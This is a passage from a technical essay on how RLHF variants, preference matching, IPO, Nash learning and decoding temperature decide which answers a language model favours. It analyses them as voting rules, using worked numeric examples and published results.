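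If 60% of people prefer blue to red, the model outputs "blue" 60% of the time. Random dictatorship would give the same result, although training never identifies any individual's favourite.

Both conditions matter because, in general, the trained odds of a against b are the base odds multiplied by the population's odds raised to the power β. With a uniform base policy, a 60% majority gets 55% of the answers at β = 0.5, 69% at β = 2 and 88% at β = 5. A developer who tunes β for general quality therefore also decides how much a majority is over-represented, probably without looking at any disputed question.

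An uneven base policy distorts the shares even at β = 1. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine people who prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30% and a model that expresses the preference as 90% to 10%. At β = 1, a base policy that writes "apples" 79% of the time would cause this even with a perfect reward model. In the extreme, if the base policy gives an answer almost no probability, the trained policy does too, whatever people prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this disappearance of minority views *preference collapse*. They point out that early stopping, which ends training before the policy reaches its optimum, cannot remove the bias, because the optimum is biased.

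With three or more answers, a uniform base policy and β = 1, the lottery equals the *Plackett–Luce* distribution, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer menus and gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). These probabilities match people's first choices if the whole population chooses as that model assumes, but the five people in the example don't. Their first choices are 60% blue, 40% red and no green, while the lottery gives 38% blue, 51% red and 11% green. No value of β makes the two match, because blue's share peaks at 38% and green's never reaches zero. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, instead change the training to target the groups' shares directly.

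### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues try to remove the base policy's influence by replacing the KL penalty. They look for a term R(π(y)), which may depend on an answer's own probability, such that maximising the average of r(y) + R(π(y)) gives the Plackett–Luce distribution for any reward. At the optimum, raising any answer's probability slightly must bring the same benefit, so

r(y) + R(π) + π · R′(π) = constant.

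If the optimum is to be proportional to exp(r(y)), then r(y) must equal log π plus a constant. Substituting this in gives R(π) + π · R′(π) = constant − log π. The left side is the derivative of π · R(π), and integrating both sides yields

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The two constants add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so we can drop them. The average of −log π is the policy's *entropy*, which measures how spread out the policy is. So if the policy can represent any distribution and training finds the optimum, the only way to match the reward model's preferences is to maximise average reward plus entropy. The entropy term has a fixed weight of one, so the objective has no parameter to tune. For a finite list of answers, this objective is the same as ordinary RLHF with β = 1 and a uniform base policy.

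A uniform base policy over all possible text works badly, for the reason the 98 poor answers illustrated. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model from 2022, with this objective, it failed to write readable sentences. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it chooses among at each step, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. The model's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, and nearly all the strings it could build from them are meaningless. The researchers suggest that the reward model doesn't penalise such strings enough.

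Their fix applies the entropy term to answers whose base probability is above some threshold and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. Among the answers above the threshold, the trained probabilities are proportional to exp(r(y)), however uneven the base policy was. With a threshold of 5%, the base policy that favours green would again lead to 51% red, 38% blue and 11% green. The cutoff is abrupt, though, and with a threshold of 10%, an answer just below it gets only about a tenth of the weight it would get just above it.

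To test this version, Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B on a public dataset of 112,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each test prompt, they generated two answers and measured the KL divergence between the trained policy's odds for the pair and the reward model's odds, where zero means a perfect match.

| Model | Standard RLHF | Gated preference matching |
|---|---|---|
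| Llama-2-7B | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.16 | 0.68 |

The improvement is real, but most of the mismatch remains for Llama-2-7B. Llama's answers also grew from an average of 108 tokens to 254, and its perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. The standard model was a weak baseline because it had hardly moved from its base policy, with a measured divergence of 0.01. When the researchers multiplied the rewards by ten, the gap narrowed to 1.53 against 1.33.

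The base policies in these experiments usually made one of two answers far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. Xiao and colleagues think length may explain this. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a longer answer is generally far less probable than a shorter one, regardless of which one people prefer.

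Preference matching removes the base policy's bias, but it keeps every flaw of the Borda ranking because the policy is still matched to the reward model. In the colour example, even a perfect match would rank red first and give 11% probability to a colour that everyone rejects.

Preference matching also favors opinions that people can express in many ways over those with a single standard wording, a bias that an ordinary base policy avoids. Suppose "blue" can be phrased in two ways that have the same fixed reward. An ordinary base policy splits its probability for blue between the phrasings, so their total after training is the same as it would be with one phrasing, 38% in the uniform case. Preference matching counts each phrasing as a full candidate, which raises blue's total to 55%.

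Even the researchers who introduced matching restrict it to prompts where the answer depends on opinion. On a factual question, a model that matched its annotators would repeat their errors about as often as they made them.

### Choosing what people compare

*Identity Preference Optimization* (IPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on comparisons. For each comparison, it penalises the squared distance between β/2 and the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Chen and colleagues study how this affects the collective choice. The "sampling" in their paper's title refers to drawing answers for annotators to compare, not to decoding.

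If μ is the distribution from which the developer draws those answers, the optimal policy is

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β · w(y)),

where w(y) is the probability that a random person prefers y to an answer drawn from μ. This is the Borda score, so IPO tilts the base policy by the Borda score itself, while RLHF tilts it by a Bradley–Terry reward that merely has the same order. Borda scores lie between 0 and 1, which means that training can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most exp(β). With uniform comparisons, a uniform base policy and β = 1, the colour lottery is nearly flat at 38% red, 35% blue and 27% green.

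Chen and colleagues hold the base policy uniform and test three weak axioms. Condorcet-top requires the Condorcet winner to be the most likely answer. Smith-top requires every answer in the Smith set to be more likely than every answer outside it. When the majority's preferences form a complete ranking, order preservation requires the probabilities to follow it. Chen and colleagues prove that IPO fails all three axioms for every μ chosen in advance.

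A Condorcet winner can have a lower average win rate than another answer. Suppose comparisons among three answers are uniform, the first answer beats each of the others with 58% of the vote, and the second beats the third with 92%. The first answer is the Condorcet winner, but its average win rate (counting a comparison with itself as a tie) is 55%, and the second answer's is 61%. For any other fixed comparison distribution μ, one can adjust the vote shares so that the first answer's narrow wins again give it a lower average than the second answer gets from its one large win.

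If the comparison distribution μ may depend on what people prefer, then for any population some μ satisfies Condorcet-top and some μ satisfies Smith-top. When nearly all the comparison answers are the Condorcet winner, the winner scores about one half because it is mostly compared with itself, and every other answer scores less than one half because it is mostly compared with an answer that beats it. For the Smith set, Chen and colleagues find a mix of its members against which every member wins at least half of its comparisons and every outsider wins fewer than half.

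In the colour example, suppose 80% of the comparison answers are blue, 10% are red and 10% are green. At β = 1, the model answers blue only 36% of the time, red 34% and green 31%. At β = 10, it answers blue 55% of the time. A model can therefore satisfy the axiom and still often fail to give the answer the majority wants.

Order preservation is harder to guarantee, because for some populations no comparison distribution achieves it. In the paper's counterexample with four answers, ranking the best above the second-best requires most comparison answers to come from the top two, while ranking the third above the fourth requires most to come from the bottom two. IPO preserves the order for any μ if preferences are *strongly transitive*, meaning that when a beats b and b beats c, a's margin over c is at least as large as both of those margins. Bradley–Terry populations have this property. The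 five people don't, because 60% prefer blue to red and all of them prefer red to green, but only 60% prefer blue to green.

Some axioms hold for every μ. If a person moves blue above red and changes nothing else, blue's score rises and red's falls, so blue's probability goes up. If two populations separately produce the same lottery, pooling them produces that lottery too.

The repair for Condorcet and Smith is circular, because to pick the right comparisons the developer must already know roughly which answers people prefer. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating this from earlier comparisons, and argue that well-trained models tend to supply good answers anyway. But using the trained model as the source has a drawback. They prove that, under some further conditions on the preferences, drawing more comparisons from highly ranked answers widens the probability gaps at the top.

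Over repeated rounds, the effect can reduce the lottery to a single answer. Chen and colleagues model a developer who draws part of each round's comparisons from the current policy and may also move the reference policy towards it. If preferences are strongly transitive, with strict differences between neighbouring answers, and each round uses the current policy as its reference, all the probability eventually goes to the top answer. Sampling at temperature one then returns that answer every time. If the developer keeps part of the original reference in the mix, the policy never collapses completely, but it can still put almost all its probability on one answer when β is large. When majority preferences form a cycle, the policy may instead keep rotating among the answers.

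The researchers simulated these updates on preferences constructed from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings published by NVIDIA. They built 4,924 strongly transitive sets of four answers and 118 cyclic ones. Stronger updates, or a reference that followed the policy more closely, drove the entropy towards zero in the transitive cases and increased the oscillations in the cyclic ones. The researchers did not retrain a language model, so the simulations show how the equations behave on plausible preferences. A real pipeline may stop long before the policy collapses.

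### Regularising the maximal lottery

In IPO the developer chooses the opponents that an answer must beat, whereas in Nash learning from human feedback they come from the policy itself. Training is treated as a game in which two policies each write an answer and a random person picks the better one. A policy that no other policy beats on average is a *von Neumann winner*, which Hollender and Kraiczy identify with the maximal lottery of social choice theory. For the five people, the von Neumann winner always answers blue.

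*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds a KL penalty for each player, in part because the model that predicts people's choices is more accurate for answers close to those in its training data. Against a given opponent, a player's best response is then a tilted policy whose reward is the win rate against that opponent. At equilibrium both players use the same policy, so

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β · P(y preferred to an answer drawn from π)).

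The formula is the same as IPO's, except that π replaces μ. The penalty τ in the Nash learning paper equals 1/β here. Solving the formula for the colour example with a uniform base policy lets us compare the two regularised rules directly.

| β | Borda score, uniform comparisons (red, blue, green) | Von Neumann winner (red, blue, green) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38%, 35%, 27% | 37%, 36%, 27% |
| 5 | 52%, 38%, 10% | 40%, 49%, 11% |
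| 20 | 79%, 21%, 0.1% | 15%, 83%, 3% |

As β rises, the policy writes "green" less often, so red's easy wins over green count for less. Blue takes the lead once green falls below 20%, at a β of about 2.3. Under the Borda rule, the comparison distribution stays fixed and red's lead grows.

*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) proves that regularisation improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, whereas the Borda rule still fails key axioms when regularised. According to the paper, this is a principled reason to prefer practical algorithms based on the von Neumann winner to standard RLHF.

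Regularisation can help by making the policy change continuously as preferences change, even though it pulls the policy towards a base policy nobody voted for. In the colour example without a penalty, the von Neumann winner switches from always red to always blue as soon as blue's support passes one half. With β = 5, blue's probability rises only from 39% to 49% as its support grows from 50% to 60%. The case for the regularised rule still depends on how strong the penalty is, because at β = 1 it puts red ahead of blue, as the Borda rule does.

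## What changes as the temperature falls to zero?

Lowering the decoding temperature makes likely answers likelier and rare answers rarer, until the model returns the same answer every time. Applied to whole answers, a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

π_T(y) = π(y)^(1/T) / Σ_z π(z)^(1/T).

As Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, the entropy of such a distribution falls steadily as T falls.

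Ordinary text-generation software applies T to one token at a time. Unless each answer is a single token, this gives a different distribution from applying T to whole answers. Sampling from the whole-answer version, called the *power distribution*, is hard because the formula sums over every possible text. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximate it by repeatedly rewriting a draft from a random point onwards and accepting or rejecting each new version according to its probability. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that current samplers still don't match the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. Answer-level temperature is therefore an idealisation, but it shows most clearly how lowering the temperature changes a vote.

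### What the temperature multiplies

Substituting the tilted policy into the formula gives

π_T(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1/T) · exp(β r(y) / T).

The exponent 1/T applies to both the base policy and the reward. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares the base probabilities and doubles the weight on the reward. Lowering the temperature therefore strengthens the tendencies the model had before preference training as well as the preferences it learned from annotators.

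If the base policy is uniform, its factor is the same for every answer and cancels. Lowering T then has exactly the same effect as raising β, so T = 0.5 with β = 1 gives the same lottery as T = 1 with β = 2. For the five people's colours, with β = 1:

| T | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 23% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | under 0.001% |

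In the zero-temperature limit, the model always answers red, the Borda winner. Blue, the Condorcet winner, falls from 38% of the answers to none. The change is gradual because red's reward is only about 0.31 points higher than blue's. Red does not reach 99% of the answers until T falls to about 0.07.

For any base policy, the limit is the answer with the highest value of

log π_base(y) + β r(y).

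An answer whose total is d higher than another's is exp(d/T) times as likely, and that ratio grows without bound as T approaches zero. In the limit, only answers that tie exactly for the highest total share the probability.

We can also see cooling as a change to the training objective. Among all policies, π_T is the one that maximises

E[log π_base(y) + β r(y)] + T · H(π),

where H is the entropy. At T = 1 this is the ordinary RLHF objective multiplied by β, because the KL penalty consists of an entropy term and a term for the average log-probability under the base policy. Cooling shrinks the entropy term, which favours variety, and leaves the other one at full strength. The model loses its reason to spread probability across several answers but keeps its reason to write what the base policy would have written.

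### How the base policy can choose the winner

Suppose the base policy writes "green" 90% of the time, and "red" and "blue" 5% each. The annotators compare the three colours equally often, so the fitted rewards are the same as before. At β = 1 and T = 1, the trained policy gives 69% to green, 18% to red and 13% to blue. Training has more than tripled red's share, but green is still the most likely answer. Green's share rises to 91% at T = 0.5 and exceeds 99% at T = 0.25. As T approaches zero, it approaches 100%, although all five people prefer red.

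As the temperature falls to zero, the model always answers green if the base policy favours green over red by a larger factor than training favours red over green. Here the base policy makes green 18 times as likely as red, while training multiplies the odds of red over green by exp(1.55β), which is about 4.7 at β = 1. The model always answers red in the limit only once β exceeds about 1.87. Changing T cannot produce this switch, because it never changes which answer is most likely.

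The result also depends on which colours the annotators compared. If the developer draws the comparisons from this base policy, annotators mostly compare red with green, and red's fitted score rises to about 3.5. Red is then the most likely answer at T = 1, with 62%, and its probability rises to 1 as T falls to zero. A dominated answer is therefore most likely to win when the developer draws comparisons from another source, such as a different model, or keeps β small.

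With only two answers, the base policy sets a quota of support that an answer needs to win at zero temperature. Suppose a share p of people prefer a to b, and β = 1. The trained odds of a are then its base odds multiplied by p/(1 − p), and at zero temperature the model returns a only if this product exceeds one. If the base policy writes a 10% of the time, a needs more than 90% support to win (75% if β = 2). In the apples example from Xiao and colleagues, where the base policy writes "apples" 79% of the time, oranges would need more than 79% support. At temperature one, the same bias only lowers a's share. With 80% support and a 10% base probability, a still appears in 31% of conversations, but at zero temperature it never appears.

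Xiao and colleagues found that their base policies usually favoured one of two answers much more strongly than the reward model did. If that is common, the base policy determines which answer wins on many questions at low temperature, including questions where annotators clearly preferred the other answer.

### Cooling compared with a stronger tilt

Developers can also make a policy more decisive by raising β, but with an uneven base policy this can produce a different winner than lowering the temperature would. The table uses the base policy that writes "green" 90% of the time. In each row, the reward has the same total weight, β/T, in both columns. The percentages are for red, blue and green.

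| Weight on the reward | Lower T, with β = 1 | Higher β, with T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18%, 13%, 69% | 18%, 13%, 69% |
| 2 | 6%, 3%, 91% | 42%, 23%, 35% |
| 4 | 0.5%, 0.1%, 99.4% | 75%, 22%, 3% |
| Limit | always green | always red |

In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) study a family of policies that separates the two effects by raising the base policy to a power α and tilting it by the reward with a separate weight. Increasing α alone leads to the base policy's most likely answer, whatever its reward, while increasing the tilt alone leads to the highest-reward answer that the base policy can write. Lowering the decoding temperature of an RLHF model increases both in fixed proportion, so the answer it approaches depends on how training balanced them. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) makes a similar distinction between training regimes that maximise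 a task reward, sharpen the base model or combine the two.

A developer can change the tilt without retraining by using *decoding-time realignment*, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. The method uses the ratio of the trained policy to the base policy, which is proportional to exp(β r(y)). Raising that ratio to a power λ and multiplying by the base policy gives

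π_base(y) · [π(y) / π_base(y)]^λ ∝ π_base(y) · exp(λβ r(y)).

Setting λ = 0 gives the base policy, λ = 1 gives the trained one, and larger values act like stronger training. Liu and colleagues use β for the KL penalty, so in their notation the same change divides β by λ. With λ = 4, the policy in the example moves from 18% red, 13% blue and 69% green to 75%, 22% and 3%, as if it had been trained with β = 4.

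In practice the method runs both models and mixes their logits, the unnormalised log-probabilities of the next token:

λ · (trained logits) + (1 − λ) · (base logits).

Sampling at temperature T = 1/λ would use only the first term. When λ is above one, the second term subtracts the extra weight that the lower temperature would give to the base policy. The mixing happens token by token, so it only approximates the formula for whole answers.

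The approximation worked well in a summarisation test. Liu and colleagues trained a T5-Large model, realigned it with λ between 0.5 and 10, and retrained it at the matching penalties. A larger model, PaLM 2, judged summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts. The realigned and retrained models performed similarly, even at λ above one, and some of those settings beat the original model. The researchers also trained a version of PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments as prose. But when they realigned it with λ = 5, it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray fragments of text. They also found that giving a simple length reward more weight made summaries worse overall, because a model can earn such a reward without summarising anything.

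These tests measured the quality of the text, not whose preferences it reflected. With realignment, the base policy can no longer keep a dominated answer in first place, but the output ultimately concentrates on the answer the reward ranks highest. Blue's share never exceeds about 26% in the example at any λ, because the reward ranks red above it. The method also needs access to both models and roughly doubles the time and memory needed for decoding. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this extra time and memory during generation by training a single model to imitate the mixture.

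### Near ties and minorities

Kim and colleagues' example of two nearly equal groups showed that training without a KL penalty gives everything to the slightly larger group. Cooling has the same effect even when training included a penalty. Let the groups have shares 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε, with a uniform base policy and β = 1. The larger group's answer then has odds of

[(1/2 + ε) / (1/2 − ε)]^(1/T).

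If one of two answers has a share of 1/2 + ε, its probability at temperature T is about 1/2 + ε/T for small ε, so a temperature of 0.25 makes its lead four times as large. A 51% share becomes 54% at T = 0.25, 60% at T = 0.1 and 98% at T = 0.01. At any positive temperature, the probability changes continuously as opinion shifts, with a slope of 1/T at the tie. As T approaches zero, this becomes a jump from zero to one as ε passes zero.

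This jump makes small errors in measuring opinion much more serious. Suppose 51% of a population prefers a, and a developer asks 1,000 randomly chosen people. The chance that most of the sample prefers b is about one in four. At temperature one, a typical sampling error of 1.6 percentage points changes how often the model answers a by 1.6 points, but at temperature zero, an error that pushes the measured support for a below 50% switches every answer from a to b.

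Training noise can decide the result in the same way when people's preferences favour no answer overall. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe three people whose preferences form a cycle in which red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one. All three colours have the same Borda score, but training noise will probably give one a slightly higher reward. If green ends up 0.02 points ahead, then with a uniform base policy and β = 1 it appears 34% of the time at T = 1, which is close to an even three-way split. At T = 0.01 it appears 79% of the time, and in the limit as T falls to zero the model always answers green.

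Minorities lose most of their share well before the temperature reaches zero. With two answers, a uniform base policy and β = 1, the model gives the answer preferred by a 60% majority 60% of the time at T = 1, 69% at T = 0.5, 84% at T = 0.25 and 98% at T = 0.1. If the same 40% minority disagreed with the majority on a hundred yes-or-no questions and users asked each question once, the model would give the minority's answer about 40 times at T = 1, about 16 times at T = 0.25 and never at T = 0.

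With a uniform base policy, the model always returns the Borda winner in the limit as the temperature falls to zero. Kim and colleagues prove that any rule that does this violates their proportionality axiom for every positive α. In the colour example, the ratio of blue's probability to its 60% share of first choices falls from 0.63 at T = 1 to 0.38 at T = 0.25, and to zero in the limit.

### How wordings split the vote

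So far each colour has been a single answer, but a language model can express most answers in several ways. Suppose an answer has a total probability q, which the trained policy divides equally among k wordings. Cooling raises the probability of each wording, q/k, to the power 1/T. Adding the k results gives the answer a total weight of

k · (q/k)^(1/T) = k^(1 − 1/T) · q^(1/T).

If the answer had only one wording, its weight would be q^(1/T), so the factor k^(1 − 1/T) is the effect of having k wordings. At T = 1 the factor is one, and the number of wordings makes no difference. With ten wordings, it is one tenth at T = 0.5 and one thousandth at T = 0.25. Above T = 1, extra wordings increase an answer's weight instead, and at T = 2 ten wordings multiply it by about 3.2.

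Wordings are rarely equally likely, but the formula still holds if k is an effective number of wordings. If the wordings have shares s₁, s₂ and so on of the answer's probability, the factor is the sum of s_i^(1/T). An answer with a few common wordings and many rare ones therefore loses less weight than it would with the same number of equally likely wordings.

Vote-splitting can also make a dominated answer win. Suppose the trained policy gives red, blue and green their usual 51%, 38% and 11%, but splits red and blue into ten equally likely wordings each and always words green the same way. The table gives the total for each colour.

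| T | Red (10 wordings) | Blue (10 wordings) | Green (1 wording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 9% | 61% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Green wins only because of how the model phrases its answers. Green has one wording, with a probability of 11%, while the most likely wording of red has about 5%. The reward ranks green last, and the base policy can give the three colours equal probability.

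*Plurality voting* has the same weakness. Each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, so ten similar candidates can split a large majority and lose to a single rival. The zero limit works like a plurality election in which each possible text is a candidate and its probability at temperature one is its share of the vote. Drawing a very large number of answers at temperature one and returning the exact text that appears most often would give the same result.

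A longer answer's probability is divided among more wordings, because each sentence adds another choice of phrasing. If every sentence has four equally likely versions, a one-sentence answer has four wordings and a five-sentence answer has 1,024. If the two answers have the same total probability at T = 1, the short one is 256 times as likely as the long one at T = 0.5, even if nobody preferred short answers.

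The winning text may have been very unlikely in the original distribution. Aboulalaâ illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time. In a hundred tosses, all heads is the most likely single sequence, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts, and a typical sequence has about ten tails. Similarly, the most likely version of a long text tends to be predictable and repetitive, and the model almost never writes it at temperature one.

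For reasoning problems, Karan and Du see the preference for concentrated probability as an advantage. In their example, one text has a weight of 0.40, and two texts that begin with a different token have 0.25 each. (The weights add up to 0.9, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The pair leads by 0.50 to 0.40 before cooling, but sampling at T = 0.5 squares each text's weight, which puts the single text ahead by 0.160 to 0.125. Karan and Du argue that this steers a model away from early steps that look likely on average but lead only to improbable solutions. Their approximate sampler nearly matched reinforcement learning on a set of mathematics problems and beat it on a set of programming problems. In a vote, the same calculation means an option with 50% of the support, split evenly between two texts, loses to a single text with 40%.

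Vote-splitting can do harm even on problems with a correct answer. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) studied *self-consistency*, which generates several solutions and returns the most common final answer. They replaced ordinary sampling with power sampling at an exponent of 4, which corresponds to T = 0.25, and drew eight solutions per problem. Scores fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 percentage points. In the setting they examined in detail, the total probability of correct solutions usually rose, but the probability of the strongest wrong answer rose more. They explain that a correct answer reached by several moderately likely routes can lose to a wrong answer with one very likely route. They used an approximate sampler, so some of the loss may come from the approximation.

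The same temperature also has very different effects on different prompts. Yang and colleagues show that for T just below one, the KL divergence between the cooled and original distributions is about

(1/T − 1)² / 2 · Var[log π(y)],

where the variance is over answers drawn from the original distribution. If their log-probabilities are close together, cooling changes little, but if they are far apart, the same setting can remove nearly all the variety. Someone who chooses one temperature for every prompt therefore doesn't choose one level of majority advantage. That level depends partly on how widely the probabilities of possible texts vary, which may have little to do with how much people disagree.

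Grouping the wordings before cooling would solve the vote-splitting problem, since each answer would then have weight q^(1/T) regardless of k. But someone has to decide which texts give the same answer. This is easy when the answer is a number at the end of a calculation, and much harder for advice or political opinion, where two similar paragraphs may differ on the point people care about. Yang and colleagues instead reweight solutions by their rank within each prompt and limit how much the most likely ones can gain.

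### Which axioms a single answer satisfies

Raising every probability to the same positive power leaves their order unchanged. An axiom that only compares the probabilities of individual texts therefore holds at every positive temperature or at none. Condorcet-top and the weaker form of Pareto efficiency are such axioms if each answer has a single wording. As the temperature falls to zero, the probability of the leading answer approaches one, however small its lead, so the limit satisfies the strict Condorcet axiom exactly when the policy at temperature one satisfies Condorcet-top.

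With the standard reward and a uniform base policy, this happens when the Condorcet winner is also the Borda winner, which is always true with only two answers and no tie. A reward fitted to majority labels also works, because it ranks answers by the Copeland rule, which puts a Condorcet winner first. An uneven base policy can help by accident. In the earlier example, where the base policy writes "blue" half the time, blue leads red by 55% to 37% at temperature one, and lowering the temperature to zero makes blue the only answer.

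When the most likely answer has only a small lead, the temperature must be very low before that answer dominates. With IPO and comparisons chosen to favour the Condorcet winner, the policy gave blue 36%, red 34% and green 31% at β = 1. Blue's share approaches 100% as T falls to zero, but it is only 55% at T = 0.1 and reaches 95% at about T = 0.017.

Lowering the temperature can greatly improve Pareto efficiency. If every dominated answer is less likely than some answer that everyone prefers to it, the most likely answer cannot be dominated, so the policy satisfies the strict axiom in the zero-temperature limit. A uniform base policy and a free Bradley–Terry score for each answer guarantee this, provided each answer has only one wording. In the earlier example, the 98 poor answers make up 92% of the output at temperature one and β = 1, about 3% at T = 0.2, and none at zero. This is a strong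 reason to lower the temperature for a developer whose main worry is that the model sometimes says something everyone would reject.

In the limit, the policy also gains *decisiveness*, meaning that it returns the same single answer every time, except in exact ties, which are very unlikely with real-valued scores. But it loses continuity and proportionality. It also loses clone independence, which it had at temperature one when training left the rewards fixed and the base policy divided an answer's probability among its wordings.

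Monotonicity still holds at temperature zero. If someone moves an answer up in their ranking and the comparison set stays the same, an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit raises that answer's score relative to every other, so an answer that was already winning still wins. While the scores are fixed, removing a losing answer from the options also cannot change the winner, which is a weaker form of Luce's independence. The voting-theory version of independence fails at temperature zero, as it does at temperature one.

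## Does the temperature setting act on whole answers?

Ordinary text generation applies the temperature T to each token in turn, not to whole answers. It rescales the probabilities to add up to one at every step, whereas the power distribution rescales them only once, over complete texts. *Power-SMC* (2026) gives this as the reason the two usually differ.

Suppose a model can give two answers, X and Y. X begins with a token of probability 0.4, and the rest of its text is certain. Y begins with a token of probability 0.6 and continues in one of ten equally likely wordings. The full text of X therefore has a probability of 0.4, while each wording of Y has a probability of 0.06. The table shows how often the model answers X.

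| T | Temperature on each token | Temperature on whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 99.5% |
| Limit | 0% | 100% |

Greedy decoding picks the token with probability 0.6, so it always returns some wording of Y. But X is the most probable single text, almost seven times as likely as any single wording of Y.

At the first token, ordinary temperature compares 0.4 with 0.6 and ignores what comes afterwards. To get the power distribution instead, a decoder would have to multiply each token's cooled probability by a correction factor, which *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* writes as

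ζ = Σ (probability of a completion)^(1/T),

where the sum covers every way of completing the text after that token. X has one certain completion, so its factor is 1. At T = 0.5, the ten completions of Y give 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The weights are then 0.4² × 1 = 0.16 for X and 0.6² × 0.1 = 0.036 for Y, which puts X at 82%.

Karan and Du call it a common misconception that low-temperature sampling draws from the power distribution. In their example, the power distribution favours a single text over a pair, but ordinary temperature favours the pair by 0.25 to 0.16. The gap can also be modest, as in a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), where the answers with less predictable continuations get 31% of the probability under ordinary temperature and 21% under the power distribution.

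### How shared openings group the votes

A token's probability is the total probability of all the texts that continue from it. When wordings begin the same way, their probabilities are therefore added together until they diverge, which changes when vote-splitting occurs. In the policy with 51% red, 38% blue and 11% green, red and blue have ten wordings each and green has one. If every text begins with the name of its colour, T = 0.25 gives 77% red, 23% blue and 0.2% green, and greedy decoding returns red. If every text begins with a different token, the votes split at the first step. The result is then the same as with answer-level temperature, so green gets 61% at T = 0.25 and greedy decoding returns green.

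Different answers can also begin with the same words. At β = 0.5 and T = 1, a uniform base policy leads to 43% red, 37% blue and 20% green. Suppose the blue and green answers both begin "A cool colour", while the red one begins "Red". The first token is then "A" with probability 57% and "Red" with probability 43%, so greedy decoding picks "A" and goes on to return blue. Blue happens to be the Condorcet winner, but greedy decoding returns it here because green's probability is added to blue's at the first token. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to each token gives 37% red, 49% blue and 14% green, whereas applying it to whole answers would give 51% red, 38% blue and 11% green.

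Greedy decoding resembles a committee that votes first between groups of options and then within the group it chose. The grouping can affect the outcome, and in a language model it depends on spelling and grammar. This violates neutrality, because renaming the answers can change which ones share an opening and therefore which one wins.

Greedy decoding can also return a dominated answer, even with a uniform base policy and a reward that ranks that answer correctly. Answer-level cooling rules this out under the same conditions. In the earlier example, each of the 98 poor answers was less likely than red, so answer-level cooling eliminated them all. But together they had 92% of the probability. If all 98 begin with the same token and red begins with another, greedy decoding picks the shared token and returns a poor answer every time.

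Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, show that greedy decoding finds the most probable text only for some distributions. They also prove that no decoder limited to querying next-token probabilities can find it for every distribution in time polynomial in the length of the text. Their hard case is a model for which every token is always equally likely, because a decoder must check every text to be sure none is slightly more probable. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ texts of 20 tokens.

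Greedy decoding can serve voters better than finding the most probable text. In the first example, the model answers Y in 60% of conversations at temperature one, so greedy decoding returns the more popular answer, while an exact search would return the less popular one. At temperature one, applying the temperature to each token is equivalent to applying it to whole texts, because drawing each token from its unmodified distribution exactly reproduces the distribution over whole texts.

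### Sampling from the power distribution

Karan and Du's sampler, which repeatedly rewrites a draft from a random point, accepts each new version with probability

min(1, [π(new) / π(old)]^(1/T) · [q(old | new) / q(new | old)]),

where q is the probability of proposing one version from the other. The first ratio favours likelier texts, and the second corrects for how easily the sampler generates each version. With enough repetitions, the accepted texts follow the power distribution.

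*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* ran this procedure for 400 steps and found that as T falls, the first ratio far outweighs the second, so the sampler acts like a simple search that keeps whichever text is more likely. The Power-SMC method instead grows many drafts in parallel, gives each a weight and periodically copies the heavily weighted ones. In a run with 64 drafts, the weight was concentrated on about eight of them within 64 tokens, and the final drafts had only six distinct openings among them. A cruder method that periodically kept only the most likely drafts reproduced most of the gains on reasoning tasks.

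The same paper also trains a model towards the power distribution, using the fact that it is a tilted policy. With the reward

r(y) = (1/β) · (1/T − 1) · log π_base(y),

the tilted policy is exactly π_base(y)^(1/T). The trained model came much closer to the target than the samplers did, but it improved accuracy beyond ordinary low temperature only when the base model was already fairly well suited to the task.

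For preference aggregation, the formula for the reward matters more than the accuracy scores. Sharpening an already trained policy in this way amounts to another round of preference training in which the policy itself supplies the only preferences. A perfect sampler would also bring back the vote-splitting that shared openings had prevented, since it would answer X in 82% of conversations at T = 0.5.

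### Removing unlikely tokens

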